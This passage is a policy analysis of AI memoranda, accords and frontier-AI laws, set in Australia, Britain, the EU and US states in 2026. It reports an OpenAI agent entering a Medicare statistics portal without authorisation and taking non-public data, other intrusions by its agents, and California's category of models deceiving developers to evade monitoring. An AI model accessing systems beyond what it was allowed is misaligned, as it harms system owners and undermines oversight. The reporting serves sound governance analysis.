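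Trump called the accord "morally binding", but he and the companies announced no means of enforcing it. Its text raises the possibility of turning the steps into law "over time", but Trump promised on the same day never to stifle AI. Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House of Representatives, told reporters that technological progress had made a House task force's earlier proposals obsolete. Companies would have had little reason that week to think a federal law had become more likely. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, doubted that it was wise to trust self-policing so much, while his colleague Shri Narayanan thought the accord balanced room for innovation with regulation.

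The companies and the White House added deadlines on 3 December, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By 31 December 2026 each company is to form an internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for putting controls in place. The controls should, among other things, stop models from accessing computer systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027. The companies also "will aim" to have a board committee meet by that date to review compliance, which is weaker wording than the rest.

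These dates improve on the 2023 commitments, since by February anybody will be able to ask each company for its auditor's name. But the announced milestones don't include publishing the auditors' findings, and each company chooses its own auditor. An auditor that hopes to keep a client has a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same problem, but they work under detailed legal rules and can face penalties for bad work.

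### The record in environmental policy

Governments have much longer experience with voluntary promises on pollution. In 2003 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development, a group of mostly rich countries, reviewed new case studies of them, covering both agreements that governments negotiate with industry and public programmes that companies can choose to join. *Voluntary Approaches for Environmental Policy*, the resulting report, concludes that the environmental effectiveness of such approaches is "often questionable" and their economic efficiency "generally low".

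Voluntary programmes may have poor results partly because of where governments use them. Most cover pollutants that no law yet controls and for which a law may be difficult to obtain, according to *How Well Do Voluntary Environmental Programs Really Work*, an article in *Resources*, the magazine of an American research institute. The threat of legislation is therefore weak from the start. Those results may be due as much to weak threats as to the limits of voluntary promises in general, and the threat of legislation behind AI memoranda also seems weak.

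#### The European carmakers' promise

In 1998 the association of European carmakers promised to cut the average carbon dioxide emissions of its members' new cars to 140 grams per kilometre by 2008, about 25% below the 1995 level. The Japanese and Korean associations promised to reach the same figure by 2009. On paper this was a much better promise than those in the AI memoranda, because it set a number and a date. From 2000 the European Union also monitored average emissions, so the public could follow progress every year.

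The European Commission's *Progress report on implementation of the Community's integrated approach* (2010) gives the results, in grams per kilometre.

| Carmakers' association | Deadline for 140 g/km | 2000 | 2006 | 2008 | 2009 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| European | 2008 | 169.2 | 159.7 | 152.3 | 145.1 |
| Japanese | 2009 | 179.6 | 161.4 | 153.7 | 142.6 |
| Korean | 2009 | 184.2 | 164.3 | 151.5 | 141.8 |

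The European carmakers missed their target by about 12 grams. The Japanese and Korean makers nearly met theirs, although the Commission notes that the financial crisis helped in 2009, when buyers changed their behaviour.

The International Council on Clean Transportation (ICCT), a research group, points out that the promise included no binding way to share the burden among carmakers, a weakness that the annual figures couldn't fix. The association had promised an average, which left no single carmaker with an obligation of its own. In 2008 the Fiat group reached 138.4 grams, but a rival that sold heavier cars lost nothing by leaving the reductions to Fiat.

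Emissions from new cars fell by only 0.6% to 2.2% a year between 1998 and 2006, according to the ICCT. In February 2007 the Commission announced that it would propose mandatory cuts. European carmakers' average emissions fell by 9.5 grams in the six years to 2006 and by 14.6 grams in the next three. The faster fall is consistent with a rising threat of legislation, but other things changed too. *How Clean are Europe's Cars?* (2009), by the campaign group Transport & Environment, attributes the fuel-saving models that carmakers introduced in 2008 partly to the coming law and partly to record oil prices and new car taxes linked to emissions. The recession then cut car sales.

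The law followed in April 2009. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EC) No 443/2009* (2009) gave each manufacturer its own target, set so that the average new car would emit 130 grams of CO2 per kilometre. The rules took effect in stages between 2012 and 2015, and from 2012 a manufacturer had to pay a charge for each year it exceeded its target. Manufacturers could still pool their targets, so the law kept some of the flexibility of the voluntary promise.

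Critics can fairly call the 1998 promise a failure, since no carmaker could owe money until fourteen years later. But the promise may have made it easier to pass the law that replaced it. It established a common target and a way of measuring cars, and the annual figures gave the Commission evidence that carmakers were going to miss the target. Without those figures, legislators might have taken even longer. A fourteen-year delay would do far more damage in AI, where the best models change several times a year.

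#### A programme that did better

Xepapadeas (2004), an economist, thinks that a successful voluntary scheme may need some mandatory features so that companies comply as well as sign. He lists the US Environmental Protection Agency's 33/50 programme as a success. It asked chemical companies to cut releases of 17 toxic substances by 33% by 1992 and 50% by 1995. Companies joined under a background threat of legislation, and American law already required them to report their releases publicly. How much the programme itself reduced releases is uncertain, because the agency launched it in 1991 but measured cuts from 1988, and so counted some earlier reductions.

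### Writing a stronger promise

Wang and colleagues recommend that governments make commitments precise, tailor them to the company, and have companies publish evidence that they kept them, for example in a report after six months. Experience with environmental commitments supports these ideas and suggests adding a legal fallback. Researchers have not tested each feature separately, so nobody knows how much each contributes. With a set date, everyone would know when to check, and outside monitoring could make breaches more likely to be noticed. If the findings are public, a breach could damage the company's reputation. A legal fallback could give the company another reason to keep its promise.

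Paragraph 2.1 of the Australian Government's memorandum with Anthropic, which covers technical exchanges about safety, has none of these features. The following replacement is invented, and its numbers are only examples.

> 2.1 Anthropic will give Australia's AI Safety Institute access to each new frontier model, including a version with reduced safeguards, at least 20 working days before first offering the model to the public, even as a preview or an experiment. A frontier model is one that is more capable overall than any model Anthropic already offers. The Institute will give Anthropic its main findings at least five working days before the planned release. Anthropic will notify the Institute within 72 hours of learning that one of its models has caused, or nearly caused, serious harm in Australia. If another government asks Anthropic to withhold a model from the Institute, Anthropic will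 tell the Institute within two working days, unless the law forbids it. A reviewer independent of both parties will check each year whether they have kept these commitments, and the Institute will publish the reviewer's report by 30 June, starting in 2027. The report will list each model and the date access began, but no confidential test results. If the report records a failure by Anthropic that the company does not correct within 60 days, the Minister will tell Parliament within a further 30 days whether the Government will propose a legal duty instead.

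The definition in (a) follows the White House's from September 2023, which compared a new model with the company's own best model. The words about previews and experiments would prevent a repeat of the argument over Gemini 2.5 Pro. Paragraph (d) covers requests like the one the White House made about British testers in September 2026. Paragraph (d) wouldn't secure access, but officials would know why they had lost it.

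The government signs the memorandum and wants it to look successful, so neither the Institute nor the department is an ideal judge. That is why (e) provides for an outside reviewer. In (f), the minister promises only to give Parliament an answer, because a minister can't commit Parliament to passing a law.

The closing note could stay as it is, so the new paragraph would have no more legal force than the old one. It would affect how easily people notice a breach and how seriously the company takes the threat of a law. In the invented figures above, a promise was worth keeping at a cost of up to 15 if outsiders noticed half of all breaches, and it would be worth keeping at up to 30 if they noticed every breach.

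Anthropic might have refused to sign this version. Twenty working days is a long time when rivals release models every few weeks, and a dated promise would have given the company a deadline it could miss. But its own announcement of the memorandum was already closer to this version than to the paragraph it signed. The government had little to trade for the rest, because its threat of legislation was weak and it had no purchasing preference to offer.

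A government can also ask for too much. The Institute was still being set up in April 2026 and could not have tested a model in 20 days, so an early deadline would have exposed the government's failure before any company's. Officials could have delayed the duty in (a) by a year. The paragraph would also need changes for Microsoft, which sells many models that other companies build and may not control when testers see them.

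The annual list of models and access dates would probably have been the most useful single addition for Anthropic to accept. It would have cost the company almost nothing to produce and revealed no secrets. The British government has declined to give Parliament the same information.

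## Australia in 2026: from memoranda to planned legislation

In December 2025 the Australian Government chose to manage the risks of AI mainly through existing laws. A year later it was planning a dedicated regulator, penalties for frontier developers and legal duties on data centres. It signed its memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft in between. The timing allows critics to argue that the memoranda delayed the law and supporters to argue that they prepared for it.

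### Existing laws and two signatures

The Australian government had planned stricter rules, but in 2025 it dropped a set of ten mandatory guardrails for AI, according to Region (2026), an Australian news site. It also scrapped an expert advisory body a few months after announcing it, having spent almost A$200,000 looking for members. According to Information Age, the government gave up on a dedicated AI act like the European Union's. In the National AI Plan that followed, ministers acknowledged "the need for legislation to keep up" with the technology but relied on existing laws and voluntary standards.

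The April memoranda suited that policy. No law required frontier developers to discuss their models with the AI Safety Institute, but ministers could ask them to. In both announcements, Ayres and Charlton welcomed AI investment "on terms that work for Australians", which in practice meant the terms each company had agreed to sign.

The Australian Government's *Senate Select Committee on Adopting Artificial Intelligence AI Government response* (2026), dated the same month, states that AI cuts across every sector and portfolio and that the country's goals required coordination between them. Three months later, the prime minister decided that this coordination needed its own office and a law.

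### The speech of 15 July

Albanese announced a set of Australian Standards for AI on 15 July 2026 in *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney. The standards would bring the voluntary data centre expectations into one framework that he called "clear, consistent and mandatory". He planned to seek the agreement of state and territory leaders in August and to bring a bill to Parliament early in 2027. He also set up an Office of AI in his own department that day, because ministers had until then dealt with AI "issue-by-issue, sector by sector".

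Most of the detail concerned data centres. The next generation of large sites would be legally required to underwrite new power supply, pay their full share of grid connection costs, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they take out. Operators would also have to minimise their water use and pay for any extra water infrastructure. The standards would limit where they could build.

The energy rule is stricter than the voluntary version because it sets a minimum, but operators might still be able to offset gas power used at night with solar power generated at noon. Albanese said operators should build "firming", meaning storage or other backup, so the bill may address this. If the bill covers only the "next generation" of data centres, existing ones will be exempt from the new duties.

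Albanese argued that Australia should act quickly because AI companies need land, energy and computing sites, and the country can set conditions on all of these before construction but has much less leverage afterwards. Officials had been less confident about the government's position in February, when they briefed Charlton for a meeting with Anthropic.

He proposed very little on the safety of the models themselves. He mentioned extremist propaganda, national security and the risks chatbots pose to children, but not any duty on frontier developers to test models, give evaluators access or report incidents. He did not mention the memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft either. He warned that trying to legislate for every risk could cost Australia investment. Announcing the same plan, Anthony Albanese promised to set out priorities for AI consumer safety "in coming weeks".

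Kimberlee Weatherall, who co-directs the University of Sydney's Centre for AI, Trust, and Governance, was not surprised by the change. "Merely aspiration and voluntary standards aren't doing a lot", she told Information Age. The data centre expectations were then less than four months old, too recent for anyone to have planned and built a site under them, so her remark is more a judgment of the voluntary approach than of its results. Belinda Dennett, who runs the industry body Data Centres Australia, said the detail of the laws would determine whether they attracted or deterred investment.

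By the time Albanese gave the speech, an OpenAI agent had been inside a government health website. The government did not know, and OpenAI had apparently not noticed yet.

### The Medicare portal incident

Early on 19 June 2026, Australian time, an OpenAI agent (an AI system that carries out tasks on its own) gained unauthorised access to an online portal for Medicare statistics and retrieved non-public data. Services Australia, the agency that runs Australia's public health insurance system, Medicare, operates the portal. OpenAI had asked the agent to research medical spending. The agent was an internal model without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public products, and it had already tried and failed to obtain non-public data from another government body, the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare.

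These details come from Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on almost 100 pages of emails and text messages. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at the request of Senator Fatima Payman. Some accounts date the intrusion to 18 June, probably because it was still the 18th in the United States.

OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patients' records or personal information, and Albanese later described the direct effects as minor. Reports differ on how many other sites OpenAI's agents entered. Head Topics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*, a copy of a news report, reports three government websites, while Information Age reported in October that there were at least five, some run by states.

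The agent was inside the portal for an hour or so, but the news took three months to reach the prime minister's office.

| Period in 2026 | Length | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June to 12 August | Up to 54 days | OpenAI had not yet recorded the intrusion |
| 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 days | OpenAI knew but did not notify the government |
| 10 to 11 September | About 36 hours | OpenAI's email sat unread in a Services Australia inbox |
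| 11 to 15 September | Four days | Services Australia checked the claim and confirmed that the portal was vulnerable |
| 15 to 19 September | About four days | The news reached the prime minister's office, national cyber security officials and the AI Safety Institute |

OpenAI discovered the intrusion only because it reviewed billions of training and evaluation runs after its agents broke into Hugging Face. Its chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, later said the company had wanted to understand more of the facts before contacting anyone. It then emailed its notice at 2.42 am Canberra time to an address where the public can report security flaws. Services Australia checked that inbox once a day. Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026) reports that *Guardian Australia* found OpenAI had used AI to help write the email.

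The email did identify the model as OpenAI's own, and the company offered a briefing and supporting evidence. Kwon agreed with a suggestion that the intrusion might never have been discovered without the email. Discouraging this kind of disclosure could leave a government less informed.

Services Australia had good reason to check an unexpected message before raising an alarm, but its staff could have warned the officials responsible for national cyber security while they were still checking. On 14 September the agency's security chief gave other technology executives in the agency an "initial heads-up", and the agency could have sent the same short message to the AI Safety Institute that day. Both OpenAI and Services Australia waited for certainty when a partial warning would have been more useful.

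A meeting between Richard Marles, the deputy prime minister, and Sam Altman earlier in September did not help either. It took place about a week before the government was formally informed, according to Head Topics. It is unclear whether Altman knew about the portal at that point.

By late September, some government staff were worried that OpenAI would announce the breach before the government was ready. Albanese made it public himself, and by 24 September the government had ordered an urgent review, as The News International's *Australia launches urgent AI governance review after OpenAI Medicare hack* (2026) reported.

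### Would a memorandum have helped?

Anthropic and Microsoft are the only AI companies known to have signed memoranda with the Australian Government. OpenAI does not appear to have had one in June, or to have signed one since. The OpenAI memorandum that Ayres, Chalmers and Charlton welcomed in December 2025, in *$7 billion infrastructure deal to boost AI in Australia*, was with the data centre operator NEXTDC.

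OpenAI does have a memorandum with South Australia, though it creates no understanding with the federal government. Godde's *South Australian Premier Peter Malinauskas pens deal with ChatGPT developer* reports that OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed it with the premier at the company's San Francisco headquarters. techAU's *South Australia just inked a historic AI deal with OpenAI* includes stronger state cyber security among the memorandum's aims. The press reported the signing on 9 August, and OpenAI had recorded the Medicare incident by 12 August. Nothing public suggests that Brockman knew about the intrusion when he signed.

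The incident therefore isn't an example of a company breaking a memorandum, or evidence that a memorandum would have worked. Neither of the April texts requires a company to report incidents, so OpenAI could have signed a copy of either one and waited the same 29 days without breaching it. An official could have complained that the silence was hard to reconcile with a promise of "technical exchanges", but not that OpenAI had broken that promise.

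A memorandum might still help indirectly, by ensuring that a company's staff and officials know each other. OpenAI already had those contacts. Its staff had worked with ministers' offices on the launch of its Australian programme, and it had a lobbyist in Canberra. It had also requested a meeting with Gallagher about AI projects and investment, according to a Department of Finance brief that lists Kwon as one of its two representatives. Federal agencies had bought small amounts of its software, including through a A$25,000 contract with the Commonwealth Grants Commission that Startup Daily reported. OpenAI still wrote to a public inbox, which suggests that the missing elements were a named contact for incidents and a deadline, and the April memoranda have neither.

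Anthropic's memorandum is also a poor guide to what the company says it would do. Its head of safeguards, Dave Orr, told a parliamentary inquiry in October that Anthropic had looked for unauthorised access by its models to Australian government systems and found none. He said it would notify the authorities of any misaligned activity "within a matter of days, or sooner". That commitment is more specific than any of the nine paragraphs Anthropic signed, and a minister could have asked for it in writing the next day.

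The case also shows how easily a notification clause could fail to cover the incidents it is meant for. If a duty covered only serious harm, a company could argue that the Medicare intrusion fell outside it, since even the prime minister called the effects minor. The invented replacement for paragraph 2.1 of Anthropic's memorandum has this weakness, and unauthorised access would be a better trigger. A deadline that starts when a company learns of an incident would also have had no effect on the first 54 days. To shorten that period, a government would need companies to monitor what their agents do during training, or to let somebody else do it.

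### The response

#### OpenAI at the inquiry

OpenAI apologised in writing on 28 September in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026). On 6 October Kwon apologised in person to the Joint Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence, a committee of both houses of parliament that was inquiring into AI. Altman had declined to appear (Pearlman, *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches*, 2026). Jo Briskey, the committee's Labor chair, called the incident "utterly unacceptable".

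Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, even with incomplete information, and was reviewing its agents' testing back to November 2025. By then the company had informed more than 100 organisations worldwide of incidents involving its agents, and it said it was spending over US$500,000 a day on the review. These are the company's own figures, but they suggest that the Australian case was one of many and that notification had been a general problem.

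OpenAI and Anthropic told the committee they would welcome mandatory reporting. *Austrálie zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, in the Czech trade publication Computertrends, notes that companies currently decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents. A legal duty to report would burden OpenAI less after its apology, since the company had already promised to do much the same voluntarily.

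#### The rapid review

The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet led the urgent review, with help from the AI Safety Institute, the Australian Signals Directorate (the country's signals intelligence agency), Services Australia and others. On 10 November the government published the review's 18 recommendations and accepted all of them. It did not publish the findings, and Albanese cited national security as the reason.

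Services Australia helped review an incident in which its own response was in question, and the public can't see what the reviewers concluded about that response. Marles said the report made clear that Australia had "really good cybersecurity protections in place". The documents Gallagher tabled two weeks later are a better basis for judging how the agency passed on the warning.

Three of the recommendations matter most for AI companies. Reviewers asked the government to:

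- consider mandatory reporting, with time limits, of AI safety incidents, including misaligned behaviour by models
- explore protections for companies that disclose incidents and near misses
- consider changes to the criminal law, possibly including a "failure to prevent" offence

The protections would resemble existing "limited use" rules, which restrict how regulators can use information that a company discloses voluntarily. Without such protections, a company has a reason to delay reporting until it has consulted its lawyers, because it may fear that the report will be used as evidence against it. But if the protections are too broad, a company could escape the consequences of a serious failure by reporting it early.

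A company would commit the proposed offence if it was responsible for developing a model that engaged in harmful conduct and had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Ordinary criminal law is poorly suited to such cases because it usually depends on what a person did or intended, and nobody at OpenAI appears to have told the agent to enter the portal. Tony Burke, the home affairs minister, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded". Toby Walsh, who had criticised the Anthropic memorandum in April, wanted the people who run AI companies to be criminally liable, because the companies are too rich for fines to deter them.

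OpenAI is unlikely to face charges. The Australian Federal Police said it had received no formal report of a crime and had not begun an investigation, according to Information Age. Head Topics reports that the agent broke no current law, but the police statement doesn't establish that. When a journalist asked Albanese whether OpenAI had avoided charges because no current law was broken, he did not answer directly.

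#### A regulator and six duties

The reviewers had asked the government only to consider mandatory reporting. On the day it released their recommendations, the government went further and announced that it would legislate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026), an analysis by an Australian law firm, sets out what companies would have to do:

- maintain security controls throughout development and deployment
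- identify and manage serious risks from their models
- allow independent evaluation of their models
- notify the government of incidents rapidly
- maintain and publish safety and security frameworks
- respond to updated standards as the technology changes

The duties would apply to every frontier AI company that wants to operate in Australia, including those that have signed no memorandum. A new regulator would enforce them with "significant penalties", and the AI Safety Institute would provide technical expertise and carry out independent assessments. The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026) quotes Albanese calling Australia a "first mover".

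The government has not published a draft bill, and by November it had not said what counts as a frontier company, an incident or a serious risk. "Rapidly" could mean 24 hours or 30 days. Piper Alderman also lists as open questions how large the penalties would be and whether directors would face them. The definition of a frontier company matters for Microsoft, which sells other companies' models as well as its own. If only the company that trains a model has to report on it, Microsoft's duties could be much lighter than Anthropic's.

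Australia would also need people to do the work, because a right to inspect a model is of little use to an agency that can't test it. Its institute is still new. Prins Ralston, head of the Australian Computer Society, asked where the trained professionals were in the plan, and there is no good answer yet. The government expected to publish further details by the end of 2026 and to introduce the law in 2027.

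#### The committee's 46 recommendations

The Joint Select Committee had sent Albanese early advice on 12 October, in a letter signed by Briskey and her Liberal deputy, Jonno Duniam. Each of the six duties reflects a recommendation in the letter, according to Piper Alderman. The committee also proposed that companies training frontier models in Australia give the Australian Signals Directorate early access to them, UA.News reported in *Australian committee recommends oversight of AI companies*. This would secure the kind of access that the memoranda lack, but only from companies that choose to train in Australia. OpenAI and Anthropic have both said that copyright law would need to change to encourage training there.

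The committee's final report, *Artificial Intelligence – the Australian way*, contains 46 recommendations. Piper Alderman's *Australia’s AI Inquiry* (2026) describes the main ones. Evaluators would work inside frontier developers with "employee-like access" to their systems, and companies would have clear deadlines for reporting incidents. A company that trains its models abroad could meet the same requirements through the international network of safety institutes. Australia would then not need to post staff to every laboratory in California, but it would rely partly on institutes whose own access can be threatened, as Britain's was in September.

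The committee suggested a limited-use rule under which regulators could not impose penalties using information that a company had to hand over, but could still investigate independently and fine the company for an incident based on evidence they found themselves. In a case like the Medicare portal, though, people knew to investigate only because of the company's email.

The committee recommended a licensing framework for data centres to enforce the new standards. It left open who would need a licence, who would issue it and how licensing would fit with planning approvals. It also called for a standing parliamentary committee on AI. That committee could regularly ask about memoranda, which ministers don't have to table. Senator David Pocock dissented on copyright and wanted no changes to the law for three years.

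None of these recommendations binds the government. Ministers dropped ten planned guardrails a year earlier, so companies may reasonably wait for the text of a bill before they spend much to prepare.

### Did the memoranda delay the law or prepare it?

The order of events gives critics some support. The government dropped its guardrails, signed memoranda with two companies, and announced safety duties for frontier developers only after an incident had embarrassed it. Ministers could point to a signed document when reporters asked about AI safety in April, but Australia had no notification rule when it first needed one in June.

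But the memoranda can't account for much of the delay. The 2025 decision against a dedicated act came before them and delayed legislation more than either could have. Albanese announced legislation just three and a half months after the Anthropic signing. Even if ministers had started drafting in December 2025, a law would probably not have been in operation by the following June.

The case that the memoranda prepared the way for legislation is strongest on data centres. The government published its expectations in March, Anthropic and Microsoft accepted them in April, and in July Albanese, Ayres and Charlton described the new standards as "building on" those expectations. Having publicly accepted the expectations, the companies would find it awkward to call them unworkable once they became law. However, the expectations applied to the whole industry before either company signed, so the government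 could have turned them into law without the memoranda.

The April texts made no obvious contribution on model safety. They contain no duty to admit evaluators, report incidents or publish a safety framework, all of which appear in the November list. The committee and the rapid review were the visible sources of those ideas. Officials may have learned useful things in private exchanges with Anthropic or Microsoft, but neither side has described any.

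The Medicare incident probably changed what the legislation would cover, but it didn't prompt the decision to legislate, because the July speech came more than two months before the government made the incident public. ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026) presents the regulator as a direct response to the incident. Some safety rules might have come anyway, since Albanese had promised to set out safety priorities, but a regulator with penalties went well beyond anything he proposed in July.

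Public opinion was moving in the same direction. In August, before the disclosure, a JWS Research survey found that 44% of Australians saw AI as a risk and 17% as an opportunity, Pearlman reported. In November Albanese said AI companies needed a "social licence", meaning public acceptance. Concern about data centres, and then OpenAI's late email, probably did more to change Australian policy than anything Anthropic or Microsoft signed.

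### What happens to the April memoranda

Neither the government nor the companies appear to have withdrawn or amended the memoranda with Anthropic and Microsoft. The texts have no end date, so they stand until somebody abandons them, though a document without legal force can also fall out of use without an announcement.

Legislation would make parts of the memoranda redundant. Anthropic's promise to align with the data centre expectations, the firmest in its memorandum, would add little once the law required the same things. Microsoft's version could still matter for expansions of existing sites, which the expectations cover but the legal duties on the "next generation" of data centres may not. The exchanges of economic data and the research on people's emotional reliance on chatbots would remain useful, because the planned duties cover neither.

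The stronger threat of legislation since July does not necessarily make the companies keep their other promises. If a law is coming anyway, they can no longer prevent it by behaving well, although officials may listen more to a company with a good record when drafting the details.

Parliament won't receive the bill until 2027, and the duties may start later. Until then, no law specifically requires a frontier developer to tell Australia what its agents have done. The government could ask Anthropic to add Orr's promise to its memorandum, with a deadline measured in hours and the address of an office staffed at night. It could ask Microsoft for the same, and offer OpenAI a memorandum that begins with that clause.

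## How memoranda compare with binding regulation

Australia has not yet published its bill, but other governments have already passed laws on frontier developers. The European Union's AI Act has placed duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models (models that can perform many different tasks) since 2 August 2025, according to Steptoe's *EU AI Act Obligations for GPAI Models Now Applicable*. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, gained the power to fine those companies a year later. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 take effect on 1 January 2027.

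The AI Act also regulates many uses of AI, such as choosing between job applicants, but its rules on models are the most similar to the memoranda.

### Thresholds, deadlines and penalties

All four laws treat the amount of computing used to train a model as a rough sign of how dangerous it might be. They measure this in operations, which are single calculations such as one multiplication. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations carries "systemic risk" and places extra duties on its provider. The American thresholds are ten times higher.

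The European and Californian laws set very different penalties. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, a company can owe up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €20 billion, that is €600 million. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) sets a maximum of $1 million per violation, or 0.005% of $20 billion in revenue. A company could be fined for several violations, but it would need hundreds to reach the European figure.

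New York's RAISE Act originally allowed penalties of $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The state cut these to $1 million and $3 million before the law took effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* reports that Illinois chose the same lower figures.

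The New York row below follows the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which rewrote the RAISE Act. The Illinois reporting deadlines come from the version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* that the state Senate passed.

| Law | Who is covered | Deadline for reporting an incident | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
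| EU AI Act | Providers of general-purpose models on the EU market, with extra duties above 10²⁵ operations | "Without undue delay" (models with systemic risk) | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California SB 53 | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only if annual revenue exceeds $500 million | 15 days after discovery; 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | $1 million per violation |
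| New York RAISE Act | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Illinois SB 315 | The same thresholds as California | 72 hours; 24 hours for imminent risk | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |

### Function by function

| Function | Memorandum | Binding law |
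|---|---|---|
| Companies covered | The one that signs | Every company above the threshold |
| Access to models | Whatever the company agrees to give | The Commission can demand access; the state laws give officials no such right |
| Incident notification | Not required in the five British and Australian texts | Required in all four laws, for a narrow class of incidents |
| Audit | None | Yearly in Illinois from 2028 |
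| Publication | The text itself, if the government chooses | Safety frameworks and reports on new models in the three states |
| Penalties | Criticism | Fines |
| Change of government or company policy | Either side can let the document lapse | The duty lasts until legislators change it or a higher law overrides it |
| Time to adopt | Nine days for Australia and Microsoft, more than four months for Australia and Anthropic | Under nine months for SB 53, more than three years for the AI Act |
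| Revision | Whenever both sides agree | Usually a new law, though the Commission can change the EU's computing threshold itself |
| Foreign companies | Those willing to sign | Those that do business in the territory |

#### Companies covered

A law applies to companies that would never sign a memorandum, but the state laws have a gap in their penalties. Under SB 53, a developer that trains a model above the threshold but earns less than $500 million a year still has to report incidents, publish basic information about each new model and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But the law's civil penalties cover only "large" frontier developers, those above that revenue. A smaller developer that hid an incident would break the law without owing any fine under it. The New York and Illinois texts have the same gap, so for a well-funded laboratory with low sales, these duties are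 closer to the commitments in a memorandum.

#### Access to models

Under the AI Act, the Commission can ask for access to a model to evaluate it, and can fine a company that refuses. This power is meant for checking compliance or investigating serious risks, and does not amount to routine testing of every model before release. Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #11* describes how a panel of independent scientists can alert the Commission's AI Office when it suspects that a model poses a systemic risk.

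The state laws require less. California requires large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and disclose how far outside evaluators were involved, but a company that involved none could say so and still comply. Google DeepMind's promise to give the British institute "priority technical access" therefore goes beyond what any of the three states requires, although nobody can enforce it. British and American testers have also received unreleased models with reduced safeguards through voluntary arrangements.

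#### Incident notification

A duty to report only helps if it covers the incident that happens, and SB 53 lists four kinds of "critical safety incident". The first two are someone gaining access to a model's weights and a developer losing control of a model, but only if a person is killed or hurt as a result. The third is a catastrophic risk that materialises, meaning a single event that contributes to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to get round monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases the risk of catastrophe.

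The OpenAI agent that entered Australia's Medicare statistics portal injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage. SB 53 would therefore not have required OpenAI to report the intrusion unless the agent had also deceived the company in the way the fourth definition describes. A company also would not have to report the theft of a frontier model's weights if the thief kept them quietly.

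When an incident qualifies, the developer reports it to California's Office of Emergency Services. That office can pass the report to the state legislature, the governor, the federal government or state agencies, but the law doesn't mention foreign governments. A report about an incident at a Sydney hospital might therefore never reach the Australian government.

New York's rules deal better with a company that waits for certainty before reporting an incident, as OpenAI did. The 72-hour reporting period starts when the developer learns enough to reasonably believe that an incident occurred, even if it has not finished investigating. Each large developer must also give the state the names of three people who will answer its questions, while none of the five memoranda includes any such names.

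#### Promises that a company writes itself

The three state laws also give legal force to promises that companies make on their own. A large developer must publish a safety framework, as the Seoul signatories promised to do, and then follow it. If it doesn't, the attorney general can sue. The laws let the company decide how demanding the framework is and weaken it later, but it must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, so campaigners would at least know about the change.

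SB 53 also forbids developers to make materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and forbids large developers to make them about whether they follow their frameworks. The ban doesn't cover statements made reasonably and in good faith. Unlike Australian consumer law, it applies even to statements made outside a company's trading activity. But Anthropic's announcement that it would share findings with Australia would probably fall outside the ban, because it was a promise to cooperate, not a claim about catastrophic risk.

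#### Audit

Illinois is the first state to require outside audits of frontier developers. Under the version of the bill that the state Senate passed, a large developer must hire an auditor every year, give it unredacted documents, and publish the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it, with sensitive passages removed. Neither the auditor nor the developer can have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's pay can't depend on the result.

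The White House accord of September 2026 sets no such rules for its auditors. But Illinois developers still choose and pay their own auditors, as the accord's signatories do. The Illinois auditors would check whether a developer followed its own framework and the law's other requirements, so a developer with a weak framework could pass.

#### Speed, revision and survival

Memoranda can take longer to agree than their supporters suggest. Australia and Anthropic took more than four months to agree on theirs. California's legislators introduced SB 53 on 7 January 2025, and it became law on 29 September, according to FastDemocracy's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025). Those dates slightly understate how long California took, because the state had already debated most of the issues over SB 1047, a stricter bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the year before.

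Other laws were slower, and would not have helped a government worried about models due within a year. The Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 and could not fine a model provider until August 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, an analysis by the law firm Wiley, recounts that New York's legislators passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 and that the governor signed it that December on the understanding that they would amend it, which they did by March 2026. The act will take effect about a year and a half after it first passed.

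A law is also harder to correct than a memorandum. If a new danger appears, a ministry and a company could add a paragraph to their memorandum in a week, whereas legislators have to find time for an amendment. But neither Britain nor Australia appears to have amended any of its memoranda with a frontier developer, so this advantage of memoranda is still theoretical.

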